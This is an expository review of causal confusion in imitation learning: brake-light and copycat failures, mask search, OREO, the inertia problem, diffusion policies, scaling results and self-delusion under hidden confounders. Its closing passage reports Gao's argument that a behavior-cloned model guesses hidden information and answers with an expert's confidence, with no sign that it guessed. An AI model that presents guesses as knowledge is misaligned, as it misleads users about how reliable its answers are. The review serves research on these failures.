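Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021). They point out that nothing in these experiments is hidden from the learner, because the recordings include the previous observation and action. If a policy takes every relevant variable into account, p(A | X) and p(A | do(X)) are the same.

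The invented recording illustrates their argument. The driver brakes whenever a pedestrian is ahead and never otherwise, whether the light is on or off. The difference between 0.9 and 0.2 appears only if one looks at the light alone. A network that fitted all 10,000 frames would have to use the pedestrian, because predicting from the light alone is wrong in 400 of them.

Spencer and colleagues therefore blame limited data, or a model that cannot represent the expert's policy. The remaining prediction error is concentrated in a few situations, and feedback from the policy's own actions makes those situations common. They repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found BC weak, and they report reasonable results with stronger optimization and different types of model.

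Part of de Haan and colleagues' evidence fits this account, since in some tasks more demonstrations made up for the cue's effect. But the objection depends on recordings in which the light is sometimes on without a pedestrian present, or off with one there. If the light came on in the same frame as the brake, the two cues would always match, and no amount of recording could separate them. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge this limit by assuming that the data cover every kind of situation. They also accept that a cause the learner can't see would be a real confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the brake-light example this way, with the road hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

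What an engineer should try first depends on which explanation is right. If Spencer and colleagues are right, a larger network and more varied recordings may be enough. But if the cues always occur together in the recordings, only information from another source can help.

### One network for every mask

De Haan and colleagues propose finding which inputs the expert's actions depend on and hiding the rest. Each of the n inputs either is a cause or isn't, so there are 2^n possible sets of causes. Each set corresponds to a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros. With two inputs, the pedestrian and the light, there are four masks, but with 30 there are more than a billion.

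Training a separate policy for each mask would be impossible, so they train a single network that can use any of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means that each input is multiplied by its mask value, one or zero, which erases the inputs masked with zero. The network also receives the mask, which distinguishes erased inputs from those that happen to be zero. Each training step draws a random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs. Afterwards, an engineer can switch policies by changing G, without further training.

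This stage uses only the demonstrations, and they may still favor a mask that includes the brake light. The next stage searches for the right mask by testing the policies. If the environment provides a reward, the search goes as follows:

1. Draw a mask, at first at random.
2. Let the policy with this mask act for a whole episode, and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the mask, which gives each input i a weight w_i.
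4. Draw the next mask with a probability proportional to exp(Σ w_i G_i), and repeat.

The regression needs one weight per input instead of a score for each of the 2^n masks. In the car example, the car would drive best with the pedestrian visible and the light hidden, so the pedestrian would get a positive weight and the light a negative one. At the end, the engineer keeps the most probable mask.

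Alternatively, the program can ask the expert for the correct action in selected states. It collects states by running the policies with random masks, and selects those in which the policies' actions differ most. It then searches for the mask whose policy best matches the expert's answers. A frame with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off would be an ideal state to ask about.

### What the search achieved

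In MountainCar and Hopper, the search by rewards took a few dozen episodes to find a policy that performed nearly as well as the one without the cue. De Haan and colleagues confirmed that the selected mask kept the true causes and removed the previous action. GAIL, a rival method that trains a policy until its behavior resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to reach the same performance on Hopper. The mask-trained network with all its inputs visible also outperformed plain BC, but by less than the search did.

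The Atari games needed an extra step because hiding single pixels would not remove an object. Another network first compressed each image into 30 numbers, or 50 for UpNDown. This compression alone lowered performance somewhat. Compared with a policy that used compressed images but was trained without the digit, the search removed all of the digit's effect in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro. To see what the search had masked in Pong, the researchers randomized those numbers and reconstructed the images. The digit changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed the same.

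Mask search with expert queries also worked in MountainCar and Hopper, where it earned higher rewards than DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards. This difference makes sense because DAgger uses the expert's answers to train the policy, whereas mask search uses them only to choose among policies already trained.

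But expert queries were ineffective in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. It is imperfect in the car example too, since the policy that copies the light agrees with the driver in 96% of the recorded frames.

The method also requires disentangled inputs, with causes and nuisance cues in separate numbers. To test this, the researchers applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three input numbers, so that each became a blend of all three. The rotation worsened the score from −137 to −145 with 30 episodes of reward-based search, and from −140 to −165 with 20 expert queries.

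Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that disentangled inputs are unnecessary. They applied the mask search to a simulated robot that passes a red cube from one arm to the other. In training, six other cubes lay in fixed positions on the table. When the researchers removed them, the success rate of an ordinary cloned policy fell from 89% to 23%. Without the extra cubes, a policy with a mask selected by reward succeeded 82% of the time, and one with a random mask succeeded 48% of the time, so some of the gain comes from training with masks rather than from the search.

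This result doesn't settle the question. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the expert's rule even if the inputs influence each other, but their proof assumes the learner already has the correct set of causes. It doesn't help when a single input combines a cause with a nuisance cue, as in the rotated MountainCar. The six cubes also never changed during training, so their presence alone could not predict any one action. The ordinary policy may have used them as landmarks, or the bare table may have been unfamiliar.

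### Information that the recordings lack

Both versions of the search use information that isn't in the demonstrations, either rewards from new runs or new answers from the expert. The search by rewards doesn't need an expert on hand, but each candidate policy has to drive, including those that ignore pedestrians, which would be dangerous on a real road.

De Haan and colleagues found that analyzing the recordings alone failed to identify the true causes in MountainCar with the added cue. Some algorithms infer causes from passive data by checking whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous observation and action are taken into account. Before this adjustment, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance cue carried 0.654. Afterward, the values fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, which wrongly implied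 that none of the three was a cause. The test fails because MountainCar is deterministic, so the previous step already determines the current inputs and they can't add any information. This violates the faithfulness assumption, and de Haan and colleagues expect the same problem in many realistic tasks.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gets the missing information by controlling how each demonstration begins. The expert starts from randomly chosen states, which breaks any link that the usual starting conditions create between a cue and the expert's first actions. The algorithm keeps an input only if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's next few actions. In a pole-balancing task, a colored square in the corner of the image showed the previous action. The algorithm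 masked the square, and the resulting policy did almost as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. In a robot-arm task, a gap remained, probably because the inputs were not fully disentangled.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded where expert human players looked and added a term to the training loss that rewards the network for concentrating its activity in the same areas. With the digit on the screen, this raised scores by an average of 27.1% over plain BC. The gaze data help because a player has little reason to look at the digit. However, the method isn't designed for cues that arise over time, such as a policy's own past actions.

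Spencer and colleagues' remedy needs a simulator. They run the policy in it to see which situations it gets into, then give recorded frames from those situations more weight in training. A car that never brakes always meets pedestrians with its brake light off. If it met them in as many frames as the driver did, the 200 recorded frames with a pedestrian and the light off would count ten times as much.

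In two recent approaches, the engineer supplies the causal knowledge directly. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) assumes a known causal graph. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) corrects a trained driving policy while it runs, using physics and geometry rather than patterns in the data to decide which cues are causes.

### Making the policy use every object

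*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, a method that requires neither new runs nor further help from the expert. A cloned policy may rely too heavily on a single object, and OREO is designed to prevent this. A first network learns to sort the parts of an image into up to 512 types, so that similar things, such as the two paddles in Pong, fall into the same or similar types. While the policy trains, OREO repeatedly hides a random selection of these types, half of them on average. The policy can't depend on the digit alone, because the digit is often hidden.

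Its developers tested OREO on 27 Atari games, with and without the previous action on the screen. They measured scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's result. The averages were:

| Screen | Plain BC | OREO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 114.9% |
| With the previous action shown | 73.2% | 105.6% |

OREO clearly improves on plain BC, but it doesn't seem to solve the problem of the digit. Adding the digit lowered plain BC's score by 8.8 points and OREO's by 9.3. OREO's advantage is about 33 points with or without the digit, so most of it must come from something other than handling the digit better. This is consistent with Pfrommer and colleagues' criticism that OREO weakens a policy's reliance on a nuisance cue but doesn't eliminate it.

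Some of the advantage may come from cues that were already in the games. Plain BC policies trained on ordinary Pong screens did badly when the score display was hidden, whereas policies trained without the display also played well with it. OREO may also help just by preventing overfitting in general. It doesn't always help. In the original DemonAttack, it scored 0 and plain BC scored 239.

OREO also outperformed de Haan and colleagues' mask search in most of the six games in which its developers ran both, although the search had 100 episodes of interaction. OREO's developers attribute the search's weak results to the difficulty of disentangling complex images. OREO avoids this difficulty because it doesn't try to identify causes. It relies on the assumption that a good policy should attend to many objects, rather than on new information.

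### What the car can still do

The car can still apply the brake, and would if the light were on, but it doesn't detect when it should start braking. The rest of its driving may be fine, because nothing in the example suggests that the light affects its steering. The car fails on the same kind of road as in the recordings, and the only new condition is that the policy is now in control.

If the car had the skill but wasn't using it, covering the dashboard would bring it out. The Pong policies that learned with the score visible did not play well when it was hidden, which suggests they lacked the skill. De Haan and colleagues' mask-trained network does play well as soon as it gets the right mask. Shah and colleagues count a skill as present if a little tuning can recover it, and by that standard the mask-trained network has the skill and an ordinary clone may not. Real policies with a nuisance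 cue tend to be less extreme than the imaginary car. In Qbert, plain BC still scored thousands of points with the digit on the screen.

It is hard to find a substantial task that the car does nearly optimally. It perfectly matches its brake to its light, but so does a parked car with the brake off. Describing the car as aiming to keep the brake as it is gives the same predictions as the rule "brake if the light is on". In this respect the car resembles the ruler classifier more than the CoinRun agent.

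If a passenger pressed the brake for a single frame, the light would come on and the policy would keep braking, even after the car had stopped. A policy with the goal of reaching a destination would release the brake, and so would one with the goal of never braking.

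## Driving policies that repeat their own previous action

A driving policy can usually infer the driver's previous action from two consecutive camera frames, even without a dashboard light that indicates it. The frames show whether the car is moving and whether it is gaining speed, which is usually enough to tell whether the driver was pressing the brake or the throttle.

Engineers have good reasons to supply past frames anyway. A single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, or that a cyclist now hidden behind a van was visible a second ago. But *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes several research groups whose policies performed best with a single frame. With more frames, the policies predicted held-out expert actions better but performed worse. Wen and colleagues attribute many of these failures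 to what they call the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats the previous action instead of responding to the scene.

### Why repetition predicts so well

Their example is a car that waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. Suppose the wait lasts 30 seconds and the camera records 20 frames per second. The driver repeats the previous frame's action in 599 of these 600 frames and switches from brake to throttle only in the last. A policy that always repeats the previous action is 99.8% accurate. At two frames per second it would be 98.3% accurate, so faster recording raises its accuracy without improving its driving.

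When the policy drives the car, the previous action is its own. If it always takes the most probable action, the car never leaves the light. If it samples from its predicted probabilities, the car has a 1 in 600 chance of moving off at each frame, so it waits 30 seconds on average, whatever the color of the light.

Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and a network can easily recover past actions from its input. Driving meets both conditions. An engineer could cover the dashboard to hide a brake light, but hiding the previous action is harder because the frames that reveal it also show how everything else on the road is moving.

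### More history, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019) in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two policies with the same architecture learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's own past positions. In the table, perplexity measures how improbable the expert's held-out actions are under each policy, so lower is better.

| Policy | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
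|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better, but it covered 46% less distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. It is strong evidence against trusting an open-loop score, but weaker evidence about the cause, because the table doesn't show what the policy with history was doing when it failed. It may have been repeating its own actions, or reacting badly to a wobbly sequence of past positions that no expert would have produced.

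### A stopped car that stays stopped

The symptom is easier to recognize in Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They cloned a program that drove around a simulated town using complete information about its surroundings. The cloned policy received one camera image, a navigation command such as "take the next right", and the car's current speed.

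Including the car's speed as an input is enough to cause this failure. When the expert's car is stopped at a red light, it is almost always still stopped in the next frame, so the network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. The resulting policy stops too often and struggles to start again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. Removing the speed input would not solve this, because the policy needs it to decide whether to accelerate or brake.

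Codevilla and colleagues measured the problem by counting the runs that failed because the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of these failures rose with the amount of data. On most tasks, 10 hours gave the best overall results. They blame a lack of variety, because extra hours in the same town mostly add common situations.

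Their remedy was to also train the network to predict the car's speed from the image. The image-processing part of the network then has to pick up visible signs of speed, such as a clear road or the state of a traffic light, and the policy depends less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

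The random seed used in training also affected how a policy failed. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in that seed. One tended to hit other vehicles, while the other crashed less but often stopped when there was no hazard, and ran out of time. The recordings evidently did not determine which of these behaviors a policy learned.

### Removing the previous action from the representation

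Wen and colleagues try to prevent the copying directly, using only the demonstrations. They split the policy into an encoder E, which turns the recent observations into a list of numbers e_t, and a decoder F, which computes the action a_t from that list. They train a third network, the adversary D, to predict the previous action a_{t−1} from e_t, and they train the encoder to make this prediction as hard as possible.

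An encoder that removed all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the current one, because drivers mostly continue what they are doing. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the expert's correct current action. While the car is waiting at the light, the adversary can predict from the current action alone that the previous action was "brake", so removing that information from e_t would not reduce the encoder's loss. In the frame where the driver moves off, the current action is "throttle", and from that alone the adversary would predict that the previous one was too. If e_t shows that the driver was still braking, the adversary can predict better, and the encoder's loss increases. The penalty thus applies mainly to information that would mislead a copying policy when the action changes.

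In formal terms, the encoder tries to maximize H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t), the uncertainty that remains about the previous action once e_t and the current action are known. The full training problem is

min over E, F and max over D of: L(F(e_t), a_t) + λ · KL − α · L(D(μ_t, a_t), a_{t−1})

Here L is an error measure such as the squared error, and λ and α are weights. The first term is ordinary behavioral cloning. The last term is the adversary's error, which D is trained to reduce and E to increase. The middle term is an information bottleneck. The encoder produces a mean μ_t and a spread for each number, and the decoder receives only a random draw from the corresponding bell curve. The KL term measures how far these curves are from a standard one, which penalizes the encoder for the information it passes on.

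Wen and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots whose policies saw the joint positions but not the velocities. They first checked that ordinary clones were copying their own previous actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, separately for the expert and for a clone that saw two frames. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah robots never started moving.

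The average rewards were as follows:

| Task | BC, one frame | BC, two frames | Wen and colleagues' method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The method beat the ordinary two-frame clone in all six tasks, although it barely helped on Humanoid. Adding the second frame improved ordinary BC in five of the six tasks, since a single frame gives no velocities. Copying the previous action therefore reduced the benefit of history but did not generally make history harmful.

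The most telling result is from Hopper, where a version with the adversary but no bottleneck earned more than twice the reward of the ordinary clone, even though its squared error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times as high (0.0095 against 0.0009). The adversary also worked as intended, since adding e_t to the current action made the previous action no easier to predict. When Wen and colleagues withheld the current action from the adversary, the error in predicting the next action rose further, to 0.0146, which suggests that the encoder was then discarding useful information.

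With image inputs, however, the improvement was not significant, and Wen and colleagues left causal confusion in image-based control an open question. This is a serious limitation for driving, where most of the relevant information comes from cameras.

### Robots that use the past too little

Later robot policies can have the opposite fault. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, studied diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining random noise. They compared how well a small network could predict each action from the one before:

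action predictability ratio = error on the expert's actions / error on the policy's actions

A ratio above 1 means the policy repeats itself more than the expert does. In three simulated manipulation tasks, older policies that output a single best action had ratios above 1, as the copycat account predicts. Diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.1 to 0.01, even though they had access to long histories.

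Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions. The ratio is indirect evidence for this, because it measures behavior rather than what the network attends to. For example, jittery movements would also be hard to predict from the previous action.

The previous action can also be useful, because it can reflect a decision that no single image shows. A driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but one who has started left should continue left. If the recordings contain both choices, a policy that chooses afresh at every moment may waver dangerously between them.

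Torne and colleagues' remedy, past-token prediction, requires the network to retain the information that Wen and colleagues' adversary would remove. The policy sees the last 16 observations and must predict the actions taken at those steps as well as future actions. This brought the ratio close to the expert's. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as transferring exactly two scoops, the success rate averaged 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies that had the history but were not trained to predict past actions almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. The robot can also generate several candidate action sequences and choose the one whose past actions best match those it took. Using five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5% on three difficult simulated tasks.

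Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) question part of this explanation in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They trained nearly 200 policies, varying the task, the network design, the length of the history and the amount of data. In a simple lifting task, a long history did not hurt performance. In two harder tasks it lowered performance when data were scarce, but the drop shrank with more demonstrations. The network design that Torne and colleagues had used performed poorly with long histories, and another design did much better.

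All of Agarwal and colleagues' standard policies already predicted past actions, but some still failed. Torne and colleagues had also frozen the image-processing part of the network after training it on short histories, mainly to save memory and time. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing it contributed to the success in some tasks, so past-token prediction may not fully explain that success.

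Agarwal and colleagues also separated failures of memory from failures of movement. In one task, a robot had to push a block to the center of a table and then back to the side it came from. With few demonstrations, policies with long histories often failed to push the block properly, but when they succeeded, they usually returned it to the correct side. This pattern looks more like overfitting than copying previous actions, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the overfitting leads the robot into unfamiliar situations. They add that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

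### Why scale might or might not help

Agarwal and colleagues found that more data reduced the harm from long histories, but Codevilla and colleagues found that it worsened the inertia problem. There are theoretical reasons to expect either result.

The case against scale begins with causes that the recordings don't show. Suppose a driver waiting at a junction looks for a gap in traffic that the camera can't see. If z stands for whether there is a gap, the best prediction from the recordings is an average:

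p(go | stopped) = Σ_z p(go | stopped, z) · p(z | stopped)

Suppose the driver goes with probability 0.9 in any second with a gap, and never without one. In a quiet town with a gap half the time, the average probability of going is 0.45. In a busy town with a gap a tenth of the time, it is 0.09. A network that learns from equal amounts of waiting in both towns, and can't tell them apart, learns a probability of 0.27, which is wrong in both. More recordings only make the 0.27 more precise. More varied recordings don't solve the problem either, unless the mix of situations in training matches the mix in use or the network can tell which situation it is in. Once the policy is driving, its own actions also change the mix.

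The argument for scale is that a large network could infer what it isn't told, such as the town from its buildings or the gap from the way other cars behave. Its extra capacity can also help it fit the frames that a shortcut gets wrong. It might learn both the shortcut and the real cause, and use each where it predicts well. Doubters can answer that a fixed set of recordings doesn't show which of several inferred causes is the right one, and that further training on new data may replace old shortcuts with new ones.

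The argument about hidden causes is weak when the camera has a full view of the traffic light. Scale should therefore reduce copying of the previous action where the true cause is visible, but there is less reason to expect this where the cause is hidden.

### Testing larger networks on more data

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) tested the visible case in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. The network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three random numbers. They measured how causal its policy was by

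c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A policy that brakes only for obstacles has an infinite score. In the invented recording from the brake-light case, a policy that relied only on the light would brake with probability 0.025 when the light was off and 0.9 when it was on, so its score c would be about −3.6. A policy that braked with probability 0.99 for an obstacle and 0.01 for the light would score about 4.6.

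Every network with nonlinear layers approached the correct policy, and deeper networks got there faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule can solve the task. This is puzzling because, with the usual log loss, a linear network has no false minimum to get stuck in. The length of the run or the learning rate may explain the failure. The results from the other networks support Spencer and colleagues' view that, when the recordings contain counterexamples, the difficulty is fitting them well.

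Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on recordings of people playing more than 40 video games. The models receive past frames and past actions, so they could simply copy. To test for this, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the action history unchanged, and measured how much the predictions changed:

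causality score = Σ KL(prediction from the original frames, prediction from the altered frames)

The KL divergence is zero when two predictions are identical, so a policy that only copied its past actions would score zero. The score generally rose with model size and with the amount of data, up to 500 million frames, or about 7,000 hours of play. This pattern did not hold for the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

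This is good evidence that scale makes a policy depend more on its visual input, but the score doesn't show whether the policy depends on the right parts of that input. A model that braked in response to a brake light would score well, because the light is part of the image. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit and their predictions on new data were getting worse.

The experiment also doesn't isolate depth, which mattered in the toy problem. The model with 600 million parameters has 9 layers, while the one with 300 million has 20. In closed-loop tests, the largest model was clearly the best at a simple shooting game. In a hovercraft race, the largest model and the model with 300 million parameters both took 37 seconds per lap, and the other two took 42 and 44.

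Some copying remained. Yue and colleagues saw pronounced causal confusion when they had little data and when the main network predicted key presses and mouse movements directly, without a separate network to decode them. They still feed past actions to the final models because the resulting behavior looks more human. They explain on their project page that people often hold a direction for several seconds or pause before acting, whereas a model without past actions tends to act continuously. Torne and colleagues likewise found that some dependence on the past is desirable.

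Differences in the variety of the data may explain the conflict with Codevilla and colleagues' result. Their extra hours of driving came from one program in one small town, while Yue and colleagues had data from many games and many players. Yue and colleagues' data also included the kind of example a driving policy needs to learn to restart a stopped car. In these corrections, which were inspired by DAgger and made up less than 1% of the total, a person took over from a model that was stuck or behaving oddly.

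### Staying stopped and aiming to stop

A car that gets stuck can keep most of its skills. Codevilla and colleagues' improved policy completed 90% of its runs on empty streets in the unfamiliar town, so it could generally steer, turn and follow its route. When stuck, it doesn't respond reliably to the signs that it should set off. Wen and colleagues' walking robot is worse off, because repeating a knee movement makes it fall, which is capability misgeneralization.

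Neither system has an obvious substantial task that it still does nearly optimally. Repeating the previous action prevents collisions when a car is standing still but causes them at speed, when a car that keeps accelerating runs into the vehicle in front. So although one might describe the stuck car as competently pursuing safety, if Wang and colleagues' policy with history was repeating its previous actions, its extra collisions fit that habit and don't fit a goal of safety.

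The response to displacement separates the two descriptions more sharply. Let v be the car's speed, and compare a policy that preserves its speed with one that corrects it toward a target v*:

Preserving: v_next = v

Correcting: v_next = v + k(v* − v)

At rest, with a target speed of zero, both cars stay still. If something pushes them to 20 km/h and k is 0.5, the correcting car slows to 10, then 5, then 2.5, while the preserving car continues at 20. It had stayed stopped only because low speed led to no throttle, which kept its speed low.

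Friction complicates the test on a real road, because a car with no throttle would roll to a halt after a gentle push whether or not its policy had the goal of stopping. A downhill slope would be more informative. A policy with the goal of staying put would brake as hard as the slope required, while one that had only learned not to accelerate from low speed might let the car roll and then drive normally once it was moving.

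## Imitators that see less than the expert they copy

In the brake-light example, the camera shows the pedestrian, so a better-trained network could learn to respond to the true cause. Other experts act on information that never reaches the imitator. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down for ice that isn't visible on the road. A self-driving car trained on their recordings gets the camera images but not the forecast. If it also uses its own past behavior as an input, it may infer from its high speed that there is no ice.

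### Two boxes and one prize

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, simplify the problem to an example with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

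Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and the expert's observations show which one but the clone's don't. The expert opened each box half the time, so the clone learns to open each with probability 1/2. No other policy based on the clone's input predicts the expert better, yet the clone finds the prize only half the time. More recordings or a larger network can't help, because that input doesn't include the prize's location.

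Now suppose the clone has picked box 1, and its own past actions are among its inputs. Before it sees what is inside, it updates on its choice as if the choice came from a recording:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 · 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

This is correct for the recordings, because the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. But the clone picked its box at random. The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which removes the arrow from θ to a in the causal graph. The factor P(a = 1 | θ = 1) then drops out, and the choice tells the clone nothing:

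P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

The clone therefore assigns probability 1 to finding a prize in whichever box it picks, although the true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

If the box contains the frog, the first calculation gives 0/0. The expert never found a frog, so this history has probability zero under both values of θ. When the choice is treated as an intervention, finding the frog implies that the prize is in the other box.

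### Failures that strengthen the delusion

The effect of the delusion on later actions is easier to see in Ortega and colleagues' second example, a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the clone pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This failure is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best arm as it is if another arm is (0.25 against 0.75). But an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best (0.6 against 0.1). The odds on arm 3 against any one other arm, which started even, are now

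Own pull treated as the expert's: 6 · 1/3 = 2

Own pull treated as an intervention: 1/3

The deluded clone thus becomes more confident in arm 3 because of a pull that failed. Each arm starts with a 20% probability of being the best, and one pull changes the probability for the pulled arm as follows:

| How the clone treats its own pull | After a failure | After a payout |
|---|---|---|
| As the expert's action | 33% | 82% |
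| As an intervention | 8% | 43% |

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. Two of the three deluded clones settled on a wrong arm, and one of them used 19 of its 20 pulls on arm 3, for 5 payouts. All three clones that treated their pulls as interventions tried several arms and were mostly pulling the best one by the end.

Vuorio and colleagues expect the delusion to be large when the expert acts predictably and the environment gives noisy feedback, because the policy's own actions then outweigh the feedback as evidence about the hidden fact. The delusion is small when the feedback quickly reveals that fact. Ortega and colleagues add that it disappears if the observations already contain the fact.

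### Why recordings alone are not enough

Ortega and colleagues' correction is to choose each action from

P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t)

where the o's are the observations so far. The policy then learns from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

A network can learn this rule through a method called counterfactual teaching. At each step, the network predicts the expert's action and then samples an action of its own, which goes into the history. The expert, who knows θ, says what they would have done, and the loss penalizes the network for giving the expert's action a low probability. Because the actions in the history were chosen without knowledge of θ, the network learns not to treat them as evidence about θ.

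This procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger is meant to correct prediction errors, so it is needed less as the learner's predictions improve. With a hidden cause, the bias remains even if the learner predicts the recordings perfectly.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert here. If the network picks box 1 in training but the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what the network would have found. Using a recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the prize was in box 1 that time. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from recordings requires assumptions about the hidden cause.

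Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings suffice under two such assumptions: the hidden fact stays the same throughout each recording, and every possible situation and action occurs in it infinitely often. A learner can then work out from each recording how the environment responds and what the expert does there. When deployed, it compares the responses it gets with those in the recordings and copies the experts whose environments responded in the same way. Since no real recording is infinitely long, their practical method lets the imitator explore the environment. It trains a second network on this exploration to infer the hidden fact from the environment's responses, then uses that network to label the expert's recordings. In their tests, this method did better than plain BC and needed no further help from the expert.

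Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, also do without the expert. They study models that predict which action goes with a successful outcome, and repeatedly retrain them on their own runs. They prove that this eliminates the delusion, and models trained on simple games showed less of it after retraining. Retraining works for the same reason as counterfactual teaching: the model's own runs contain both lucky and unlucky guesses. However, someone has to record which runs succeeded.

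### When the history reveals the hidden fact

A learner that starts without the expert's information can sometimes catch up. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which the history eventually reveals the hidden context and the learner can recover from its early mistakes. They show that methods that train on the learner's own runs can match the expert's average reward in the long run, because only persistent errors affect that average. Their guarantee for BC adds up the errors from every step, including the unavoidable early ones. They also prove that in some tasks these early errors do lower BC's reward.

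They tested this on the five-armed machine, varying how often the expert pulled a wrong arm and how often the feedback was false. Both learners used exact probabilities, so neither a poor network nor a lack of data could explain the results. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The clone matched the expert in some settings, but in others it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so even after 2,000 pulls it was right in only one run in five.

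A tiny change in the settings could turn success into failure. Ortega and colleagues' machine suggests why. Each time the clone pulls a bad arm, the action multiplies its odds on that arm by 6, while the feedback divides them by only about 1.7 on average (the square root of 3, using the geometric mean), so the clone grows more confident. With more reliable feedback or a less consistent expert, the feedback can outweigh the action, and the clone eventually abandons the arm. Consistent with this, Swamy and colleagues found that clones coped with worse feedback when the expert made more mistakes.

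They also trained neural networks to make simulated robots run at a target speed, which the expert was given. In one task, the learner was told only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and in the other it was given the target after 200 steps. Adding the last five steps of history to the learner's input sharply lowered BC's average performance in both tasks, but DAgger's did not fall sharply. History usually helped BC in Wen and colleagues' robot tasks, perhaps because their expert had no target that was hidden from the learner.

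### Copying an expert's confidence

Leo Gao argues in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) that a clone can also act with unjustified confidence before it has any past actions to misread. People who demonstrate a task seldom ask about things they already know, so a model trained on their demonstrations learns to ask just as seldom, although it knows less. The best possible clone averages over what the person might know, like the driving policy that couldn't see the gaps in traffic at a junction. Sampling an action from this average amounts to guessing the hidden information and then acting like an expert who had observed it, with no sign that the model guessed.

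The clone may still be a perfectly calibrated predictor of the expert, even though how often it answers reflects the expert's knowledge instead of its own. Suppose the expert can answer 95% of a set of questions and says "I don't know" to the rest, while the clone can answer only 60%. If the clone says "I don't know" as often as the expert, it guesses on at least 35% of the questions.

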